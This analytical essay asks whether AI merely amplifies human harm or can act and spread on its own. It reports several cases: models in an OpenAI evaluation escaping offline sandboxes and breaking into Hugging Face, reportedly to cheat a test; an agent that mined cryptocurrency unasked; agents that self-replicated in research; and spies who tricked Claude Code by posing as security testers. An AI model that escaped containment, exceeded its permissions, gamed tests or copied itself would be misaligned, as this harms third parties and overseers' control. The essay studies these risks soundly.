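# When AI Multiplies Human Harm and When It Causes Harm on Its Own

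## The dispute and the terms it needs

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of danger it is. Some see AI as an amplifier that multiplies the harm people already do through fraud, attacks or the abuse of power. On this view, the harm rises and falls with those people's effort and ends when they stop. Others hold that some AI systems can also take harmful steps nobody asked for, or copy themselves from machine to machine, so that the harm continues after the people involved stop acting. Similarly, a virus or weed that a traveller carries into a new country can spread there without any more help from the traveller.

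In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described two cases that show the contrast. One is ordinary fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia and probably in or around the city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to its intended victims. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers. Their communications suggest they may have reached hundreds of targets, and their chats mention victims who lost thousands of dollars. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, as OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). ChatGPT gave this network translation, fluent prose and convincing fake pictures.

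In the other case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, on computers that should have had no internet access. The models found a way online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

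Commentators soon disagreed over whether the models had "gone rogue". Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous abilities, and mentions an article of July 25 whose headline denied that the models had gone rogue. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, recommends scepticism about the whole narrative. Some of the disagreement is about the facts, but a good deal of it arises because "rogue" has no agreed meaning.

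The two cases differ in how the harm relates to what people were trying to do. In Cambodia, every false message served somebody who wanted a victim deceived, and the messages would have stopped if the scammers had stopped working. At OpenAI, people wanted to know how capable their models were. Nobody wanted Hugging Face broken into, and the intrusion went on for days with no person keeping it going. The amount of harm doesn't distinguish the cases, since the fraud may well have hurt more people. Human involvement doesn't either, because OpenAI's staff designed the test, reduced the models' safeguards for it and supplied the computers.

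### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how large it would be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "any event or activity" with the potential to cause harm. Chin's definition is more useful here because something can be a hazard even when nothing is happening. In Chin's example of biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The model is a hazard for as long as it exists, but the risk changes with who can access it and what they want.

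The dispute over amplifiers is about kinds of hazard, and settling it would not show how large the risks are. A self-copying program confined to a disconnected computer is a hazard that carries almost no risk. A chatbot used by ten thousand fraudsters could cost their victims a great deal of money, even if it never copies itself and does only what the fraudsters want.

### Models, agents and weights

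An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a description into a picture. An AI agent is a model with tools and a task. It chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as creating files, using websites or handing work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says agents differ from earlier generative models because "they can act".

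Both that agenda and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* add that agents work with little to no human oversight. Lack of oversight makes it easier to miss harm the user didn't want, but it doesn't by itself make an agent more than an amplifier. An agent that works unsupervised through a fraudster's list of victims is doing what the fraudster wanted.

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, these models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks. Publishing weights is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can keep downloading,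 copying and sharing the files indefinitely.

That makes an open-weight model hard to recall, like a virus or a weed, but it does not make the model spread by itself as they do. A person normally decides to download each copy, even if there are a million copies and no one can withdraw them.

### Self-direction and self-propagation

A system is self-directed when it takes harmful steps that no person asked for or intended. Agents routinely choose their own steps, which is mostly why people use them, and that alone does not make them self-directed in this sense. For example, an assistant that tries a second airline's website after the first one crashes is not self-directed, because that step is neither harmful nor unwanted.

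The definition does not involve consciousness. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk and found that a considerable proportion tied loss of control to states such as consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. They object that this makes the discussion highly speculative, and that the plausibility of AI escaping human control remains "highly contested". Their objection is a good one against those papers, but it is weaker against self-direction, because an investigator can check for self-direction by comparing a system's instructions with the record of its actions, without deciding whether the system feels anything.

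The boundary between these two kinds of harm is still unclear. Someone who tells an assistant to get concert tickets "by any means" has asked it to act, but probably not to commit a crime.

A system is self-propagating when it makes working copies of itself without further human effort. A copied file of weights does nothing until something runs it, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as the deployment of a complete, functional replica, including the weights, application code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, sets a stricter condition in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026): the copies must be able to repeat the process. Without that condition, a program that copied itself once would count as self-replicating even if the copy could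 not do the same and the number of copies soon stopped growing.

Self-propagation also depends on what a model's operators let it access. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model cannot normally read its own weights. However, an agent with access to the file system that holds them could copy the file and start a new instance. The same model may therefore be able to propagate in one setting and not in another.

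A hazard can have either of these properties without the other:

| | Makes no copies of itself | Copies itself without further human effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes no harmful steps beyond what people intend** | An image generator that people use for forgery | A computer worm |
| **Takes harmful steps nobody asked for** | An agent that oversteps its task | An agent that spreads copies of itself unasked |

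Members of the Cambodian network, for example, used ChatGPT to forge documents, generating images of fake passports and legal notices. The image generator makes a picture only when a person requests one.

A worm is a program that uses computer networks to spread itself. One definition in the IADC Lexicon's entry *Worm* specifies that it can put "a complete working version of itself" on other machines. According to a page from the engineering society IEEE, one worm can infect thousands of machines within minutes if conditions are favourable. The same page describes this as "self-directed replication", which shows how easily people confuse replication with self-direction. An ordinary worm is not self-directed in the sense that matters here, because its author wrote every step beforehand and the worm carries out those steps on one machine after another.

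An AI agent can misbehave while pursuing a user's request or without any instruction, and neither requires it to copy itself. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant's attempt to fulfill the request led to what Axios describes as the country's first known autonomous AI hack. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency without being instructed to, using computing power set aside for its own training.

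The remaining combination is the hardest to illustrate. Palisade's researchers showed in a test that agents running open-weight models could break into a series of machines and leave working copies that continued the chain. But the researchers were looking for this result, so the test is better evidence of self-propagation than of self-direction. A full example would be an agent that spread in this way when nobody wanted it to. One experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes closer to testing for this by giving agents the routine job of balancing a computing service's workload and examining whether they replicate themselves while doing it.

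A hazard is autonomous if its harm continues or grows without further human effort because it is self-directed, self-propagating or both. The universal form of the amplifier view is that every AI system belongs in the top left cell of the table. One sound example from any other cell would refute this claim, but it would not show that such cases are common or that they do much damage compared with fraud.

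Automation alone does not move a system out of that cell. Another scam network, which OpenAI reported in February 2026, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and messages that its members prompted by hand. The chatbot can presumably continue conversations while its owners sleep. But it is still an amplifier, because its owners want those conversations, it does not create more chatbots, and somebody has to keep it running and collect the money.

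### Misuse, accident and structure

An older way of dividing AI risks may seem to cover all this already. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe how analysts had come to sort the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. In an accident, the AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

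Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this pair too narrow because it draws attention to the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's situation and incentives. Their historical example is the railway system of 1914. On one prominent but still debated account, its interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and so helped bring on the First World War, although the trains worked as designed and no one misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also reconsidered a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car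 look bad beside its competitors.

The scheme has lasted, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar threefold division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. However, the boundaries between the scheme's categories are known to be unclear. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter points out that negligent but unintended disasters fall somewhere between misuse and accident. Another, Rohin Shah, observes that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, so "accident" does not reliably mean that nobody was at fault.

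Even with clearer boundaries between its categories, the scheme would not answer the present question, because it sorts harms by how they come about and the amplifier dispute is about what keeps them going. A computer worm counts as misuse if a criminal releases it, an accident if it escapes from a laboratory, and a structural risk if rival states build stocks of worms because each fears the others, but it spreads in the same way each time. The "accident" category likewise holds both the car crash, which is over in seconds, and the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which the models kept finding new ways forward for days. Chin separates such cases by asking whether a model fails at something people want or succeeds at something they don't want. Chin also records whether a risk comes from humans, AI or both, which is close to asking about self-direction. But none of the seven dimensions in Chin's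 scheme captures whether a hazard can copy itself.

### Whom or what precautions should address

The answer determines where precautions should be aimed, and OpenAI's two responses in 2026 had different targets. To obstruct the scammers, OpenAI banned accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, it focused on the model and the machines around it, quarantining the weights of the model chiefly responsible, delaying training runs and beginning to build more isolated test environments. If AI is only ever an amplifier, most of the effort should go into obstructing the people who misuse it, and the critics whom Bareis and colleagues describe are right that worry about uncontrollable AI draws money and attention away from present abuses. If some AI systems are autonomous hazards, catching criminals will not stop an agent that has no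 criminal behind it. Once such an agent has begun to copy itself, even finding the person who started it no longer helps much because, as Palisade's researchers point out, someone has to disable every copy.

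## The argument that AI only amplifies what people do

Many who see AI as only an amplifier are still very worried about how people will use it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) fears "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans" more than AI wiping out humanity. The article appeared on September 21, 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, in response to a series of public warnings. In one of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

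People who make the strongest version of this argument accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, and that people could do enormous harm with it. But they say AI systems have only the purposes people give them, so behind each harm is someone who wanted something or was careless. In their view, the harm lasts only while those people keep working at it, and the machines also need people for chips, electricity and repairs. Governments and companies have long experience of obstructing criminals and disciplining careless firms. Proponents think they should get better at that, and that time spent preparing for machines that act alone is wasted.

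### Three versions of the claim

This argument runs together claims of very different strength, and a little notation helps to separate them. Suppose that people would do an amount of harm H without AI, and that AI multiplies it by m. Let A be whatever harm AI causes or continues without further human effort. Then

total harm = m × H + A

Real harms will not divide this cleanly, but the formula makes the disagreement easier to see. The impossibility version of the claim is that A can never reach the scale of a catastrophe. The timing version is that A could become that large one day, but is negligible now and will stay so for a long while. Supporters of the priority version think that money and attention prevent more harm today if they go towards reducing m × H. This view doesn't depend on a forecast about A, so someone who expects A to be large in ten years could agree with it.

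*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) defends the impossibility version, arguing that the idea of rogue AI contains a contradiction. The usual fear is that a machine will pursue a harmless request so single-mindedly that it deceives, blackmails or seizes resources to fulfil it. According to the essay, chess engines do pursue their goal this blindly, but they work in a closed world where the rules already define every situation they can meet. To cope with the open world, it argues, a system would have to step back when events frustrate its plan and ask whether the plan still makes sense. A system that could do this would notice that its instruction had become absurd, and one that could not would not be general enough to be the all-powerful machine people fear. The essay calls language models "plot extenders" because they continue a story somebody else began and cannot question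 the story itself.

Experiments can't settle the whole argument, because much of it concerns what general intelligence is, but two of its steps look doubtful. The first is that a system has to be general before it can be very dangerous. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not they could reflect on their plans. The second is that an agent able to question an absurd plan will replace it with a harmless one. People question their plans all the time, and some still do terrible things. No small incident refutes the impossibility version of the argument, because that version is about catastrophe. But a series of increasingly large incidents would make it hard to say where the supposed limit is.

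The timing version depends on what AI can do and what it has access to, so it can go out of date. Scientific American's 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat* is already partly out of date. Despite its title, the essay, by an author from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, argues that AI is dangerous only in a philosophical sense, because people who leave their judgements to machines get worse at judging. It mentions a thought experiment in which an AI told to get a table at a popular restaurant shuts down phone networks and traffic lights to keep other diners away. The essay calls such scenarios science fiction, because AI could not plan the intermediate goals and had too little access to critical infrastructure. The point about planning no longer holds. OpenAI's models kept finding new ways forward for days, and the Australian assistant's hack began with a request to book a fitness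 class, a task much like booking a table. The point about infrastructure still has some force, since that hack was far less serious than switching off a city's traffic lights.

Evidence for the priority version has to be comparative. Counting fraud victims helps show how much damage misuse does, but not whether another million dollars would achieve more against fraud or against escaping agents, or whether worry about autonomous AI takes money from fraud prevention. The break-in at Hugging Face is barely relevant here, because supporters of the priority version can agree that nobody asked for it and still think fraud matters more.

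### AI as an existential risk factor

A person can believe that AI amplifies other dangers without believing that this is all it does. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses two terms from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover. An existential risk factor may not cause such a catastrophe itself, but it makes one more likely or weakens people's ability to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity's prospects but could push the countries fighting it to use nuclear or biological weapons that would.

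Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that AI systems that existed in 2022, or were clearly on the way, can act as risk factors of this kind. They examine how AI affects the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and how it affects information security. One of their paths does not require any AI system to do something its owners don't want. It starts with rivalry between the United States and China. If each government believes it must win a race in AI, it has less reason to cooperate with the other, insist on safety precautions or hold back from autonomous weapons. War becomes more likely, and money that could have been spent on reducing other dangers goes to the race.

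Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. If the chance of nuclear war this century were 10% without AI, and an AI arms race raised it by half, AI would account for five percentage points of risk without launching a single missile. (A risk factor is a slightly wider idea than an amplifier, because it includes anything that weakens the response to a natural disaster, such as false information during a pandemic that nobody started.)

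The paper describes plausible paths but does not estimate how likely they are. It also does not support the claim that AI only amplifies what people do. Much of the earlier literature is about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that they "do not deny that some such risks are valid". They wanted to add weaker systems to the list of dangers. In the formula, they argue that m is larger than people had noticed, and they leave A open.

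### The demand for a path to extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers replied in the magazine Noema with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, asking for a concrete account of what would have to happen for that risk to become realistic. They allowed for the sake of argument that superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task, might one day exist. They also accepted that extinction by such a system is "not an impossibility".

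They looked for one in the history of life, where they say one species has driven another extinct in three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its environment. Competition seems unlikely to them because AI gets its resources from people. Humanity would be dispensable to an AI only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres, and all the logistics between them. As for hunting, an AI could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that an AI could control, which would be alarming even if the AI were stupid. Altering the environment would require a vast expansion of computing, and "data centers do not build themselves".

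Richards and colleagues call each of these steps a checkpoint, a visible change that would warn people that the danger was becoming real and give them a chance to intervene. They also consider the objection that a superintelligence could talk people into building what it needed. In response, they recommend working on the manipulation that already exists, much of it by human scammers using AI.

It is reasonable to ask for a path to extinction, and the dependence on factories and power plants is a real obstacle to any AI that might try to do without people. But the checkpoints only help if people recognise them in time and are willing to stop, which is hard when each step towards automation is profitable. A hazard can also fall far short of extinction and still be autonomous, so an argument that AI cannot exterminate humanity does not show that AI only amplifies what people do.

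One of their own examples counts against their argument. To show that intelligence does not decide which species survive, they cite the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species. The plants had no intelligence or goals, and any harm they did came from spreading.

Richards and colleagues combine this timing argument with an argument about priorities, since governments pass a limited number of laws and researchers and the public have limited time and attention. They compare the case for preparing against rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from being wrong is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is infinite, so the same reasoning would justify dropping everything else. This is a good objection to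 anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but not to someone who treats the loss as finite and puts its probability at several per cent. The dispute is then about whether that probability is right.

They also expect some rules to conflict. Limits on publishing AI models might help prevent an autonomous AI from emerging, but could make the industry less transparent and more monopolistic. They think research on extinction should continue, but with lower priority than present dangers.

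### "Normal technology" before and after the summer of 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a much fuller account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they offer this as a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation. The risks they take most seriously include inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They argue that people and organisations cause these harms by using AI for their own ends, and that the technology is only "an amplifier of existing instabilities".

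Their account of misuse explains why they would rather defend against people than restrict models. A phishing email, for example, tricks its reader into giving away a password. The model that writes the text has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, because the harm comes from what the sender does with the text. So they would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They expect the same defences to protect against misaligned AI.

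Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that more research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold and more observation is unlikely to remove it. Their version of the argument is therefore about timing, and new evidence could overturn it.

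One reason to expect reassuring evidence was that organisations give a system important work only after it has behaved well in less important work, so dangerous systems should fail early. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

Kapoor and Narayanan were still mainly concerned with misuse when they wrote in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026, before the incidents. They acknowledged that slow adoption by businesses doesn't protect against misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. But they opposed tight government restrictions on who can have powerful models. They argued that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which inspectors can track,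 and that rivals can match the leading models within months. They also objected that restrictions burden the companies that make the tools instead of "the malicious actors who cause harm".

The Hugging Face break-in had no malicious actor of that kind. It also happened during an evaluation, which was supposed to catch bad behaviour before anybody gave the agents important work. Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. They now say that agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and they want AI companies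 to be liable for what their agents do. They think known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research.

They have also kept many of their earlier views. They still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to deal with specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would put additional money into controlling agents before trying to improve the agents' goals. And they think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the behaviour became public while the agents were still "far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces". This is somewhat encouraging, but agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the evidence.

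The other authors who wrote after the incidents did not change their views in the same way. Archer and Suhendra think the break-in shows the limits of AI's generality, so they see it as consistent with the argument. Franzen still puts human misuse first. The Noema reply, the Scientific American essay and the paper on risk factors date from 2022 or 2023, so they cannot be responses to the incidents.

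### The argument in four premises

With the different versions separated, the reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. AI systems have no ends of their own.
2. Behind every AI harm stands a person who caused it.
3. The harm therefore follows human effort and stops with it.
4. So managing human-driven risks is enough.

This is a reconstruction, and several of the writers above would reject part of it. The impossibility version requires the first three premises to be true of every AI system that anyone could build, while the timing version requires them to be true only for some years. The priority version does not depend on them. It requires only a weaker form of the fourth premise, that human-driven risks should come first.

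**Premise 1** has a philosophical reading and a practical one. Archer and Suhendra defend the philosophical reading, that a language model cannot make a plan its own because it cannot take responsibility for it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) makes a related complaint, that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The practical reading is that AI systems pursue only what people set them to pursue. The rest of the argument needs this reading because it predicts behaviour. It would be false if a system worked persistently towards a harmful result that neither its developer nor its user had asked for, and found ways around obstacles.

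Defenders can reply that such a result was only a means to a goal people had set. Fortune's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, and people had set that test. This reply may keep the premise true, but it makes the premise much less useful. If an AI can reach a goal people gave it through harmful steps nobody wanted, it can be self-directed without having ends of its own.

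**Premise 2** has legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour and neglect what managers decided "risk building the company's defense for it". They may well be right. But "caused" can mean several things. If it means only that somebody built the system or switched it on, the premise can't be refuted, because people build every AI system, and it doesn't help predict how the harm will develop. The step to premise 3 needs a stronger claim, that some person wants the harm or keeps it going. A thorough investigation would refute that claim if it found designers, testers and careless managers behind a harm, but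 nobody who wanted or sustained it. Such a case would not excuse the company. Kapoor and Narayanan hold companies responsible for their agents and still describe the incidents as a loss of control.

**Premise 3** is the easiest to test, since it predicts how harm changes over time. If scammers work twice as hard, there should be more fraud, and if they all stop, the fraud should end. Harm that began when nobody was attempting any, or that kept growing after everyone responsible had stopped, would count against the premise. Only effort towards the harm counts. Richards and colleagues are right that AI systems cannot maintain themselves without people, but the people who run power stations and data centres are not trying to help an escaped agent. An agent that depends on people could also be hard to get rid of, as city rats are, even though they live largely on what people grow, store and throw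 away.

**Premise 4** can follow from the other three, because if every harm depends on people working to cause it, stopping those people is enough. It could also be true without them if defences against human attackers work equally well against AI systems acting alone. For example, a company that fixes a flaw in its software stops both kinds of intruder from using it. Serious harm would refute the premise if it got past good defences against misuse, or if people could prevent it only with measures they would never need against a human criminal, such as isolating a model during its own tests or tracking down every copy of it.

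## Harm that grows with human effort

According to premise 3, harm from AI follows human effort and stops with it. To make this exact, let E be the effort people put into causing some harm, in hours a week, and let k be the harm that each hour produces. Then

harm per week = k × E

If AI raises k from k₀ to k₁, the multiplier m in the earlier formula is k₁ ÷ k₀. For example, a fraudster who works 40 hours a week and cheats people out of $50 an hour does $2,000 of harm a week. A chatbot that triples the takings raises the harm to $6,000. In a week when the fraudster is too ill to work, the harm is zero with or without the chatbot. For a pure amplifier, this is true however large m is.

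The earlier formula multiplied H, the harm people would do without AI. Effort is a better starting point, because some people would do no harm without AI however hard they tried. Someone with no training might spend a year on a biological weapon and fail. H is then zero, and so is any multiple of it, but the same year's work might succeed with an AI adviser. Here k₀ is zero and m has no finite value. The AI is still an amplifier, because the danger ends if the person gives up.

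AI can also change E, the amount of human effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes people caught misusing its model Claude, points out that cheap automated attacks make it worth going after victims who were not worth the trouble before. If AI triples the harm per hour and also leads people to put in twice as many hours, the total harm is six times as large, though all of it still depends on people continuing the work.

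### The stopping test

An amplifier can be recognised by whether new harm stops once the people behind it stop. Victims don't get their savings back when a scammer retires, and stolen medical records may stay on the internet for good, but neither fact means that the scam or the theft is still going on.

Automation complicates the test, because people can start a process and leave it running. Suppose a hacker has 1,000 stolen logins and a script that copies the victims' new emails every night. The hacker goes to prison, but the script keeps running. If a tenth of the remaining logins stop working each day as victims change their passwords, about 480 still work after a week and about 40 after a month. This harm outlasts the effort but shrinks over time. Similarly, a minefield can kill people decades after the soldiers have left, but it doesn't gain new mines.

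The harm from an autonomous hazard doesn't necessarily fade after people stop contributing to it. A program that copied itself faster than people removed it would be on more machines a month after the hacker's arrest than on the day of the arrest. An agent that sought new victims on its own initiative could also keep the harm going. So besides checking whether harm continues the next day, one has to know whether it depends on what people left behind or on new targets the system finds itself.

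### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the extra success that AI gives people at a harmful task, compared with the tools they had before. Anthropic uses the word for how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. That is the right comparison, but investigators can't observe how a real crime would have gone without AI, so their estimates rest on their judgement of what the criminals could have managed alone. An experiment can measure what people manage without AI by including a second group who don't have it.

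Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked without guidance or protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

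Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked AI tools. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and chatbot users succeeded about six days sooner. Even that difference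 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The cell-growing figures show why the baseline matters. People with chatbots were about 1.25 times as likely to succeed as the internet group. If the comparison group had worked without the internet and only 10% had succeeded, the same chatbots would have appeared to raise success almost sevenfold, even though much of that increase would have come from YouTube. The smaller number is the useful one for judging how dangerous a chatbot is, because a would-be attacker already has the internet.

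The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than its main result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, though a tenfold effect looks very unlikely for these people and models. The participants were also given things a real attacker would have to find, including the laboratory and its supplies, and they never had to combine the steps into one project.

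The models used in the trial are now old. Anthropic tested its own 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. It described one user who had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm, and drafting a grant application is far from making a virus. But this user was an expert with a 2026 model, and the trial's results, which came from novices using 2025 models, don't rule out much larger uplift for such a user.

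Chatbots in this role are amplifiers, whatever the right value of m, because they gave advice and a person still had to do the pipetting.

### When AI does most of the work

AI is less obviously an amplifier when it carries out nearly the whole attack. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

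Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. An operator entered a target, and Claude explored the target's networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in.

If people did 10 to 20% of the work, each hour of human work corresponded to five to ten hours of work in total. In general, if AI does a share s of the work, the multiplier for work is 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The multiplier for harm may be lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The multiplier for work rises steeply as the human share shrinks, but the total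 remains a multiple of human effort as long as the attack needs those few minutes of human work.

This attack needed its human operators. They chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. If they had stopped working, the campaign would have stopped at the next approval. They also had to trick Claude into taking part by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defences. Claude's harmful steps were the ones its operators wanted, so Claude was not self-directed in the sense used here, however little they typed.

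Anthropic could also end Claude's part in the campaign, and did so over the following ten days by banning accounts as it identified them. The spies seem to have given other teams their access to some of the networks, so the harm may have continued elsewhere, but only if those teams used that access. Anthropic saw only what went through Claude, so its estimate of the human share leaves out anything the spies did with other tools.

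Larger operations followed in 2026. Anthropic's September report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They broke into one software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which keep people signed in, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a similar operation by a single attacker seeking money. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

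The human share of the work may be heading towards zero. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". In November 2026 Google announced what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026) attributes the attack to people in the headline *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, while The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, mentions no hackers. Both can be accurate, since hackers can intend an attack that AI carries out unsupervised.

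What people contribute has changed, though. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now stood out by how well they orchestrated AI rather than by their technical skill. In its September 2026 cases, people still did much of the work of choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. The most automated attacks did not always do the most damage. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

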